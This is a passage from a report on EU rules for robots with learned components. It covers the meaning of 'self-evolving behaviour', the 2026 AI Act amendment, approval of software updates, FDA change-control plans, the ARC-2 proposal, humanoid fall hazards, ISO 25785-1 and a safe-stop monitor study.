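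Annex III also requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. No neural network could meet a strict reading of this requirement, because every network makes some mistakes. But the annex accepts that the state of the art may not let a manufacturer fully meet an objective. The manufacturer must then come as close as possible, which again leaves the acceptable miss rate unspecified.

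The Regulation requires decisions to be recorded but doesn't specify how much detail the record needs. A detector that makes 30 decisions a second around the clock makes about 946 million a year. At 100 bytes each, the records take up about 95 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Storing the pictures from three cameras as well, at 100 kilobytes each, would take about 284 terabytes. Without the pictures, though, an investigator who saw that the network had found nobody couldn't tell whether someone was there.

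Manufacturers have already complained about a similar requirement, to log interventions and versions of safety software for five years. In January, the agricultural machinery industry and others said in CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) that companies didn't know what the authorities expected from this log. The Commission has since issued guidance on the log, but not on recording decisions.

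### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen network?

None of the Regulation's 38 numbered definitions covers "self-evolving behaviour". The passage on evolving behaviour in Annex III only describes which hazards a risk assessment must include, although IBF Solutions treats it as a definition of AI.

The narrow reading of "self-evolving" covers only systems that can keep learning in use, which would exclude a frozen network, whose parameters stay fixed after training. The wide reading also includes frozen networks, because their behaviour evolved from data during training. The choice of reading affects most products, since most machine learning models no longer change once they are in use (Intertek, 2025).

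The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading. A frozen network doesn't evolve, because its behaviour changes only when an engineer retrains it. Annex III also refers to hazards that arise during the machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after sale. The Commission's original wording would have covered any AI system with a safety function, so the change may have been meant to exclude some of them.

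The wide reading fits the law's reasons better. These are given in the recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recital 54 of the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) justifies third-party assessment by the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A person detector that has stopped learning still depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

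Both sides can cite recital 55, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The laser scanner's software meets both conditions. A frozen network can no longer learn, so it seems to meet the first, but no engineer programmed it to recognise people, so it doesn't clearly meet the second.

Intertek argues that whether the Regulation applies depends on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. On this reading, the Regulation could cover frozen networks. Intertek sells certification and would gain work from a broad reading, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

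Under the narrow reading, the two entries in Part A would also cover very few products. Annex III forbids changes during use that could cause danger, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 requires components in a safety function to finish learning during development, so a manufacturer who follows both will seldom have a safety function that keeps learning. It would be odd for lawmakers to create two categories for products that hardly exist, although they may have wanted a restriction in place before anyone tried to sell one.

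The wide reading, by contrast, can be too strict. It might require a notified body to assess even a fitted straight-line formula for stopping distance, where an outside assessment would add little.

The law's wording supports the narrow reading, but its purpose supports the wide one. Until a court or the Commission clarifies the term, a manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading risks having to withdraw a robot from sale.

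### Guidance from the Commission

An editorial group is drafting the Commission's guide to the Regulation. In November 2025 the group expected first drafts by February 2026 but reported that few experts were responding (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission's expert group on machinery agreed that cybersecurity and AI should be the guide's main focus.

The expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. They cover cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines. In October the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, so manufacturers have no official answer about frozen networks, with only weeks left before the Regulation applies.

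Even a finished chapter won't settle the matter completely, because the Commission confirmed in April that the guide will not be binding (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). When the group discussed seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text over any interpretation in the guide. That warning also applies to the guide's interpretation of "self-evolving".

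### The person detector and the grasping policy

The consequences for a frozen person detector depend partly on how the manufacturer sells it. Part B of Annex I includes protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. A manufacturer may assess a Part B product itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The standards for scanners and camera pairs exclude complex classification of objects, so they don't cover a network that distinguishes people from trucks. A manufacturer who sells the detector separately therefore needs a notified body on either reading.

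The dispute matters most when a manufacturer builds its own detector into a robot. Because nobody sells the detector separately, it is not legally a safety component. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer can assess the whole robot without a notified body, even though no standard covers the network. On the wide reading, point 6 requires a notified body. The same network could therefore need an outside assessment when a supplier sells it separately but not when a manufacturer builds it into a robot, although its failure would endanger a worker equally in both cases.

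A learned grasping policy with no safety function doesn't fall under Part A on either reading, because both entries require that the system ensure a safety function. If a scanner protects people whatever the policy does, the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the robot. The policy may still have to meet the requirement to stay within its task and movement space, most clearly if it keeps learning in the warehouse.

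| Learned component | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body, until harmonised standards cover it | Notified body always |
| Frozen person detector, built into the maker's own robot | Self-assessment | Notified body for the detector |
| Frozen grasping policy, no safety function | Self-assessment | Self-assessment, with limits on task and movement space |
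| Grasping policy that keeps learning, no safety function | Self-assessment, with limits on task and movement space | Self-assessment, with limits on task and movement space |

### How the AI Act applies to robots

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in all industries and sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI component of a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine requires a third-party assessment. A vision system that detects people could therefore have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

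*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of this overlap. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. For products in Section B, the AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but its requirements for them no longer apply directly.

The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and offer protection consistent with the AI Act. The requirements to carry over include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

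This would fill a gap for the person detector. The detector's reliability depends on the quality of its training data, but the Machinery Regulation's section on control systems sets no requirement for that quality.

But the dispute over "self-evolving" could limit the effect of the new requirements for high-risk systems. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector built into its maker's own robot needs no third-party assessment, so it probably wouldn't be high-risk either, and the requirements wouldn't apply to it.

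The grasping policy is unlikely to be high-risk. According to the 2026 amendment, a system meant only for automation or better performance doesn't fulfil a safety function. The amended definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, so a policy that drops boxes might qualify. Even then, the policy would be high-risk only if the robot needs a third-party assessment.

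Some robots stay directly under the AI Act. Medical devices are still in Section A, so from 2 August 2028 the Act's requirements will apply to a surgical robot with a high-risk AI component. A warehouse robot that also rates workers' performance could be high-risk because of that use, in which case the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027.

### What applies between January 2027 and August 2028

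From 20 January 2027, a new robot must meet the Machinery Regulation in full, including its requirements on self-evolving behaviour and its rules on notified bodies. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to the robot, and the delegated acts may not have been adopted by then.

Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. But if the new AI requirements apply to the product, the European Commission expects the manufacturer to meet them too. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole examination.

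Until the EU has harmonised standards or common specifications on high-risk AI for machinery itself, manufacturers of high-risk systems may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI. These standards can help with managing risks and data, but because they cover every kind of AI, they are unlikely to set a limit on how often a camera may miss a worker behind a box.

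IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* mentions plans for a separate request to the standards bodies on AI-enabled machinery. The 2026 amendment also lets member states allow tests of high-risk machinery in real conditions before sale, which may give developers more practical evidence.

Manufacturers may have little time to prepare for August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this period by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by early June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension. A company designing a robot arm in 2027 has to guess what the act will require of arms it sells after August 2028.

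### Industry and the trade unions

Industry's main complaint was that a manufacturer might have to assess the same component under two laws. An assessment is also a fixed cost, which is a greater burden for small companies. If it cost €50,000, for example, it would add €50 to the price of each arm for a company that sells 1,000, but €2,500 for one that sells 20. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union.

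The AI Act already let manufacturers combine its risk and quality management with the procedures under other laws, so the overlap was smaller than this suggests. The change also postpones much of the work instead of removing it. If the delegated acts copy the AI Act's requirements closely, a manufacturer will avoid a separate legal process but still have to collect much the same evidence about its data and tests.

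Industry groups have also jointly asked the Commission to delay some of the new provisions, as IBF Solutions' *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI regulations* describes. CEMA, mainly discussing cybersecurity, argues that unclear requirements and a late guide will lead authorities and notified bodies to interpret the rules differently, which will produce different levels of safety across the EU. The complaint is reasonable for AI too, given the dispute over "self-evolving". But a delay would leave the gaps in the 2006 directive open for longer, and clear guidance would solve the problem without one.

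Trade unions fear that the change will weaken the protection of workers. One reason for concern is that it replaces requirements already in law with ones the Commission has yet to write. EUROGIP concludes that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. The amended Machinery Regulation does not restore the AI Act's requirements if the Commission misses the deadline.

Supporters of the change can reply that the Commission has a legal duty to keep protection consistent with the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements also apply about 18 months before the deadline for the delegated acts. Moving machinery to Section B doesn't remove any protection before August 2028, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products don't apply until then. But the same amendment postponed those requirements by a year.

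The unions have a stronger case on the duties of employers. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and to have trained people oversee it. The list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect doesn't include these duties, and the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses companies that make and sell machines. Other EU law already requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology. That would cover introducing the camera at the pallet, but this law doesn't specifically require a trained person to oversee the network.

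## What happens to an approval when the software is updated or keeps learning?

A manufacturer's declaration or a notified body's certificate is based on tests of one version of the robot's software. An update can make those tests out of date, and retraining a neural network may mean repeating all of them.

### Four kinds of change

| Case | What someone approved | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
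| Frozen model | One set of parameters | Nothing in the model, but perhaps the workplace |
| Periodic update by the maker | The previous version | The parameters, in the same way on every robot |
| Adaptation by the user | The version the maker delivered | The parameters of the robots at one site |
| Continuous learning in use | A starting version and a method of learning | The parameters, all the time and perhaps differently on each robot |

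Even a frozen model's approval can go out of date, for instance when a factory introduces dark uniforms that the tests didn't include. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years. If neither the product nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews the certificate through a simplified procedure, without repeating the tests. This procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether customers' workplaces have changed.

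When the maker updates the model, it can test the one new version before release. If 50 customers each adapt the model to their own boxes, there are 50 versions, and the maker may never have seen the pictures the customers used. If the model learns continuously, there is no finished version to test, because its parameters have changed again by the time the testers have a result.

### When a change is a substantial modification

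Under the old Machinery Directive, a big enough change to a machine could require a new CE marking. The directive gave little guidance on which changes were big enough, so manufacturers, integrators and safety experts had to judge for themselves, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The Machinery Regulation now defines a "substantial modification". A physical or digital change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

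1. Someone makes the change after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either a new guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must carry out the conformity assessment and take sole responsibility for declaring that the machine meets the Regulation. In a line of several machines, this applies only to the machines whose safety the change affects. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

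The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change doesn't require a new guard. A dealer who retrains a robot's person detector before delivery could easily meet this condition.

An update the maker planned is not a substantial modification. But the maker must consider it in the original risk assessment, because the Regulation counts foreseen digital changes as part of the machine's lifetime. The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A sentence in the manual about "regular improvements" might show that the maker planned to update the model, but it doesn't give enough detail to assess an update's risks.

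The Commission's guide may eventually clarify this. After the April 2026 meeting, CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* reported progress on the text about substantial modification, but none of the four chapters IBF Solutions lists as published covers that topic.

The fourth condition suits mechanical changes better than software changes. Suppose a factory retrains its person detector and the new version misses more people. Workers are in more danger until someone notices, but the factory can correct the problem by restoring the old version or slowing the arm, without adding a guard. Read literally, the definition therefore doesn't cover this change.

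### A grasping model retrained every month

Suppose a company has sold 1,000 warehouse robots and retrains their grasping policy every month. A scanner stops the arm whenever someone crosses a fixed line. The company planned the updates, so they are not substantial modifications. The policy has no safety function, so no notified body has to assess it.

The company still has to check that each version fits the original risk assessment. A new version that grips boxes by one corner may drop more of them, and the scanner can't prevent that. A short test with heavy and damaged boxes before each release would be sensible.

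Suppose a warehouse retrains the policy itself to handle glass bottles. If the maker supplied a retraining tool and allowed for glass, the maker foresaw the change. If not, the change is unforeseen, and it creates a new hazard because the arm may break a bottle and throw splinters past the line. A plain fence might be enough, and since it wouldn't change the safety controls, the fourth condition wouldn't be met. But if workers need a gate with a switch that stops the arm, the warehouse has to modify the safety control system and becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot.

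### A retrained person detector

If the maker retrains the robots' person detector, the planned update is again not a substantial modification. But if the detector has a type-examination certificate, the maker must tell the notified body about any change that may affect conformity, and the notified body must approve the change in an addition to the certificate. Retraining will usually require this approval, since the new version might miss people whom the old one detected. With monthly updates, a five-year certificate could need about 60 additions.

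Approving the maker's whole quality system may suit frequent updates better, because the notified body examines how the maker designs and tests its products. However, a good retraining process can still produce a bad version, so the maker would need firm criteria for rejecting one.

The rule on additions applies to the approved type, the design that the notified body examined. It clearly covers new robots that the maker sells with the retrained detector. The Regulation is less explicit about installing that detector on robots already in use, so a cautious maker would wait for approval before doing that too.

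If "self-evolving behaviour" is read narrowly, a frozen detector that a manufacturer builds into its own robot needs no certificate, so nobody outside the company has to check the updates.

Monthly updates also leave too little time to collect evidence from use. In 30 days, 1,000 robots running non-stop accumulate only about a quarter of the 3 million failure-free hours needed for performance level d.

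Customers should not be able to retrain the detector unless the maker can rule out dangerous results. The robot must also identify its installed safety software and record any modification to it, so that an inspector can check whether someone has replaced the approved version.

### Do the law and the technical guidance conflict?

The Machinery Regulation allows a safety function to keep learning in use after an outside assessment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, allows AI to keep learning in use only where it has no effect on a safety function.

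| Component that keeps learning in use | Machinery Regulation | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector that triggers a stop | Possible after assessment by a notified body | Learning only during development |
| Grasping policy that affects how often the robot has to stop | Possible with the maker's own assessment | Learning only during development |
| Grasping policy with no effect on a safety function | Possible with the maker's own assessment | Learning in use possible |

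The Regulation and TR 5469 do not conflict legally, because TR 5469 is only guidance and a manufacturer who finishes all training before sale can follow both. The Regulation sets out who must assess a learning safety function and what the result must achieve. TR 5469 describes the methods engineers had for showing that such a function is safe.

In practice, though, the first row leaves a manufacturer with a legal procedure but no accepted technical method. The manufacturer would have to convince the notified body that nothing the detector might learn could make it dangerous, and testing the starting version can't show this. The manufacturer might instead let the robot collect pictures during use, train a new version elsewhere and test it before installation. The detector would still improve from experience, but through periodic updates.

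The technical guidance is stricter than the law for the grasping policy in the second row. A manufacturer could legally let the policy keep learning without an outside assessment, even if it gradually triggers more stops. To follow TR 5469, the manufacturer would have to freeze the policy or change the safeguard so that the policy no longer affects it.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve certain future changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, for which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes three elements:

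- **Planned modifications:** what the manufacturer intends to change.
- **Method:** how it will develop, validate and install each change.
- **Impact assessment:** what effects the changes could have.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application, as Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The manufacturer still has to document them.

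At least one robot has such a plan. In a letter of 27 June 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared the plan for Maestro, a two-armed robot from Moon Surgical that holds the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. Its ScoPilot feature uses machine learning to find instruments in the video, so that the camera can follow the tip of whichever instrument the surgeon has chosen.

The plan allows Moon Surgical to retrain this component with new data so that it detects known types of instrument more accurately and recognises more brands. The company may also add one new type, the cautery hook, which cuts and seals tissue with heat. Each new version must pass the same kinds of tests that were used for the instruments already cleared, with equivalent performance measures. The company ran the original tests on separate videos, which included instruments from brands that were not in the training data. It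 required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to meet its target, so a good average from a few videos would not have been enough.

A Moon Surgical employee installs each new version, and users receive a release note and a new manual. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, or makes a major change to the intended use, it needs a new clearance.

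Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity* reports that Moon Surgical expects the plan to let it release new versions more efficiently. This could save considerable time. The application that first added ScoPilot took 220 days, according to Innolitics, and the one that included the plan took 88.

Such plans don't seem to be routine for surgical robots. FDA records show none for the da Vinci SP or Versius Plus clearances of December 2025, or the AquaBeam clearance of June 2026. They don't show whether the makers asked for one, or whether these robots contain a component that would need one.

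Maestro is also an easier case than a person detector. The surgeon watches the video and can take over if the camera follows the wrong instrument, whereas a worker behind the palletising arm may not know that the detector has missed them. A plan for the detector would therefore need stricter tests, such as a minimum result for every posture and light level. It would also have to rule out changes such as moving the cameras or using the detector in a new kind of workplace.

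### Assurance cases updated from field data

A change plan covers updates that the manufacturer expects. An assurance case can also help with unexpected problems if the manufacturer keeps comparing the case's claims with data from robots in use. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) calls this a dynamic assurance case.

Suppose the safety case for the person detector includes the claim that it detects workers within ten images, and the manufacturer expects at most one late detection in 1,000 approaches. After a customer changes its lighting, the robots there record one late detection in 200. The claim no longer holds at that site, so the manufacturer slows those robots, looks for the cause and retrains the network. Before releasing the new version, it repeats the tests for every claim that depends on the network, including claims about sites that had no problems.

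The method works only for problems that the robots record, so finding complete misses still takes a second sensor. The manufacturer also has to decide which old field data still count after an update.

### ARC-2: measuring the distance from what was approved

Eide and Holt's own proposal, published in November 2026, would make approval depend on continuous monitoring. It works in five steps:

1. **Set a baseline.** The certifier records the range of behaviour it has approved and the conditions in which it tested the robot.
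2. **Measure four deviations from it.** These concern the model, the robot's tested abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings.
3. **Compare them with triggers.** A collision or excessive force triggers an immediate response. So does one extreme deviation, such as losing the ability to recognise people. Smaller deviations count in combination.
4. **Respond in proportion.** The robot may get closer monitoring, fewer permitted tasks, a suspension or a complete withdrawal of its approval. If only the surroundings have changed, the certifier repeats the certification or revises the permitted conditions.
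5. **Restore approval gradually.** People first confirm each of the robot's actions, then supervise a trial. An audit follows, and a robot that has lost its approval completely must also pass certification again.

Recording the software version is of little use for a model that keeps learning, because the version keeps changing. Eide and Holt would instead check the model against a range of changes approved in advance, and they cite the FDA's plans as a precedent. Bad results can automatically reduce the robot's permissions, but good results only make it eligible for human review. This is a sensible precaution, since a grasping policy may score higher simply because the warehouse has started to stock easier boxes.

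The proposal also treats withdrawing approval and stopping the robot as separate steps. If a robot loses its approval while lifting a patient into a wheelchair, for example, it should bring the patient to a supported position before stopping.

Nobody has yet shown that ARC-2 works. Eide and Holt report no trial on a robot or in simulation, no false alarm rates and no values for the triggers. They do not fully define how to calculate the distance from the baseline, and accept that in practice it would be a set of indirect measurements instead of a single number. They also leave open whether withdrawing approval is itself a safety function that needs a performance level. If it is, the monitoring software would need much the same evidence as any other safety software.

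For a person detector, the second step is the hardest, because the monitor needs an independent way to detect people in order to check whether a new version misses more of them.

### The cost of checking and of not checking

Reassessing every update can leave a known fault in use for months. Suppose a robot's person detector misses a worker once in every 100,000 approaches because of a new kind of protective suit, and the maker has a corrected version ready. If workers approach each of 1,000 robots nine times a day, there would be about eight more misses during an 88-day review and about 20 during a 220-day review.

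Skipping the review can be worse. If the retrained version detects workers in the suits but misses one in 10,000 workers for some other reason, the same fleet would miss 27 people in 30 days. The maker might not find out until one of them was hurt.

The maker can reduce the harm from a delay by restricting the robots during the review, for instance by lowering their speed or bringing back a laser scanner. It could also lower the confidence score at which the existing network stops the arm. Every picture that triggered a stop before would still trigger one, so the detector wouldn't miss anyone it previously caught, although it will raise more false alarms. A retrained network might miss people the old one detected, even if the only purpose of retraining was to correct a safety fault.

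## How can a robot be made safe if it falls when its power is cut?

When the palletising arm makes a protective stop, its brakes lock the joints, so the arm stays in place without power. A two-legged robot needs power just to stand, because its motors must keep adjusting the joints to balance it. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot collapses and may land on someone, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains.

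Engineers call a robot dynamically stable if it must keep actively balancing and may fall when its power is cut. Examples include some four-legged robots and robots that balance on two wheels. Most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing, according to IEEE (2025).

### The energy, reach and speed of a fall

The American company Agility Robotics builds a humanoid called Digit that carries boxes and bins in warehouses and factories. The newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A simple way to estimate its fall is to treat it as a stiff, uniform rod that tips over at the feet. Its centre of mass starts halfway up, at 0.905 metres, and ends on the floor:

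energy = 129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.905 m ≈ 1,145 joules

A 10-kilogram box would have to drop almost 12 metres to land with the same energy as the falling robot. The moving parts of a Class I robot, the weakest kind in ISO 10218, carry at most about 0.3 joules. Walking at 0.5 metres per second, the maximum speed that China's new standards suggest near people, adds only 16 joules to the energy of the fall.

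If Digit 5 fell, its head would land up to 1.81 metres from its feet. The robot can reach 2.2 metres high, so if it fell with its arms raised, it could hit someone about 2.2 metres away.

The time a worker has to move away depends on how far the robot is leaning when it loses its balance. For a rod of height L at an angle θ from the vertical, the angular acceleration is (3g ÷ 2L) × sin θ, so the fall starts slowly and speeds up. The table assumes the robot starts from rest and the worker takes 0.75 seconds to notice the fall, then walks away at 1.6 metres per second.

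| Lean at the start | Time until the robot hits the floor | Distance the worker can walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.8 s | 1.7 m |
| 5° | 1.3 s | 0.8 m |
| 10° | 1.0 s | 0.5 m |

A worker half a metre in front of the robot has to walk about 1.3 metres to get beyond where its head would land, which is possible only in the first case. A step to the side would be shorter, but the worker has to see which way the robot is falling. If the robot's knees give way instead, its body could reach the floor in little more than 0.4 seconds. It would fall across a smaller area, but nobody nearby would have time to react.

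### Balance as part of the safety function

A humanoid can stop more safely if it moves into a stable position before cutting its power. The battery, leg motors, tilt sensors and balance software all have to work until it reaches that position. If one of them fails during the stop, the robot may fall, so all of them are part of the safety function.

Balance control often uses machine learning, with developers training it in simulation by trial and error. If the robot relies on balance control to stop safely, the safety controller can order the stop but needs the learned component to carry it out. The robot then loses the main advantage of the palletising arm's setup, where the scanner and brakes protect people whatever the learned model does.

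Such a balance controller would probably have usage level A1 under ISO/IEC TR 5469. Moving it outside the safety function is difficult if nothing else can keep the robot upright. A manufacturer could write a conventional program to make the robot sit down, but that program would have to take over from any posture the learned controller might leave the robot in.

Operating hours can't yet show that falls are rare enough for performance level d. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if none had fallen in that time, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that falls happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, and performance level d requires a far lower rate.

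### ISO 25785-1

ISO is writing a type-C standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1. Its title refers to "dynamically stable industrial mobile robots (legged, wheeled, or other forms of locomotion)" and avoids the word "humanoid". Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, said the industry can't easily agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. ISO instead chose the property that causes the hazard, dynamic stability. Robots that look nothing like a person may also fall when they lose power, and a humanlike body on a wide wheeled base may stay upright.

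The proposal for the standard, BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, describes the gap the standard should fill. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks, excludes self-balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces. ISO is also drafting ISO 26058-1 for other industrial mobile robots, but that standard leaves self-balancing ones to ISO 25785-1.

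The new standard will apply to robots that travel on the ground in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots that people ride or wear, floor-cleaning robots, and hazards such as climbing vertical surfaces or carrying molten metal. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a person, for instance by remote control. A humanoid controlled this way in a factory would therefore be outside the standard, even though it would fall with the same force as one the standard covers. Part 1 covers only the robot, and ISO plans a Part 2 for integrators.

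ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, which Franklin considers fast. By February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and by June the text had reached the committee draft stage. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the committee was still reviewing the text in September and that member countries would vote on it next.

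DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version is also planned. But the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, about 16 months before ISO's target date. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer has to show in some other way that its robot meets the law.

The public summary of the draft doesn't mention learned control. The technology company Novanta, which has people in the working group, gives some indication of the group's approach to it in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. The group wants to define safety outcomes, let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, and leave room for progress in AI-driven control.

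A standard might require the robot to reach a stable position within a set time after any stop command. Testers could apply this requirement to learned controllers too, but the standard would also need to specify how many postures, floors and loads they must try. The committee may find limited research to draw on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer dealt with standards.

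### Ways to prevent a fall or make it less dangerous

Manufacturers can combine several protections, but some of them stop working in the very situation that causes the fall.

| Protection | If the robot loses all power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled sit or kneel | Fails unless already complete | Takes time and needs working balance control |
| Distance from people | Works if everyone is already far enough away | Takes a lot of floor space |
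| Lower mass | Works | Robot can usually lift less |
| Wide wheeled base | Works | Robot can't climb stairs |
| Fall prediction | Fails | Causes unnecessary stops |
| Backup power | Works if only the main supply has failed | Doesn't help with a broken joint or a software fault |

Digit 5 uses the first two. When it detects a person, it can move away, stand still or sit down. Sitting reduces the energy of a later fall. If it lowers the robot's centre of mass to 0.45 metres, for example, about half the energy is left.

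The robot has to finish sitting before anyone comes within reach of a fall. If it takes 0.1 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to sit, without moving forward, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.56 metres in that time. Adding the 1.81 metres the robot could reach in a fall, and the same 0.30 metres of allowances as for the factory arm, gives a separation distance of 4.67 metres. The arm needed only 1.19 metres at a speed of 1 metre per second.

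Many warehouse aisles don't offer such a clear view. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops down as a person comes round a corner. A person who first appears 2 metres away is almost close enough to be hit by a falling robot before it has begun to sit. Sensors mounted in the building could detect people earlier, and at least one company, Fort Robotics, sells controllers that combine information from such sensors.

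Making a robot smaller greatly reduces the energy of its fall. If a designer halves every dimension and uses the same materials, the robot has an eighth of the mass and its centre of mass is half as high, so it falls with a sixteenth of the energy. But customers want robots that lift heavy boxes, and Agility's Digit has become heavier. An earlier version weighed only 65 kilograms at nearly the same height as the model that Agility wants to operate without barriers, according to t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*. The newer model therefore falls with about twice the energy.

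Other makers have changed how the robot falls or replaced its legs. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes both approaches. The German company Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to recover its balance. If that fails, the robot collapses onto itself instead of toppling over. This should protect people a metre or two away, but not someone right beside it.

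Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder says that the robot "will not fall". That depends on the load. If a 100-kilogram robot has a base that extends 0.3 metres in front of its centre of mass, it tips forward when it holds more than about 43 kilograms 1 metre in front of its centre of mass. Slopes and hard braking lower this limit. The manufacturer can calculate these limits in advance, which is much easier than justifying a learned balance controller.

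A robot needs little backup energy to sit down when its power is cut. If it draws 1,000 watts and takes 2 seconds to sit down, it uses 2,000 joules, less than a twentieth of what a phone battery holds. A small battery or capacitor that releases its energy quickly could supply this. It would prevent a fall if the main battery's connector came loose, but not if a knee motor seized.

### An experiment on predicting unsafe stops

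Even a controlled stop can go wrong if it starts at a bad moment, such as when the robot is leaning over a conveyor. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise these moments. Their robot, a Unitree G1 a little over 1.2 metres tall, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it elsewhere and put it down.

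The team recorded the robot's posture and position during real runs. They then loaded each recorded moment into a simulator and triggered a stop, during which a separate controller tried to bring the robot to a standing position with its arms at its sides. They labelled the moment safe if the simulated robot reached that position without falling or hitting anything, and unsafe otherwise. They trained the network on these labels and added more examples from the kinds of situations the network often misjudged.

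In one set of 6,820 moments from this task, a stop command would have gone wrong about 35% of the time. Most of the simulated failures were collisions of the upper body, for instance when an arm swung back to the robot's side, so the experiment is weaker evidence about falls.

On five new runs of the real robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. The stops took place only in simulation, so the results depend on how well the simulator matches the real robot.

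In simulated tests, the network identified 88.8% of unsafe moments on a floor with normal grip, but only 74.7% on a floor with more grip. The robot's feet could no longer slide a little as it braked, so it tended to tip over. Laying rubber mats in a factory could therefore cause the network to miss more unsafe moments, even if its software stayed the same.

With a stricter setting, the network identified 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets SIL 2, but IEC 61508 lets a SIL 2 function fail up to once in 100 uses only if it has to act no more than once a year. If an unsafe moment occurred every hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of them would miss about one a week. Most of these misses would hurt nobody, because a miss matters only if the robot has to stop at that moment, but reaching SIL 2 would still require far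 better evidence.

The network is more useful for planning. If stops usually go wrong while the robot is picking up an object, engineers can keep people away from the conveyor or change how the robot reaches for the object. The network currently warns a human operator, but the team expects that robots could later use it to avoid risky positions themselves.

### How makers deploy these robots now

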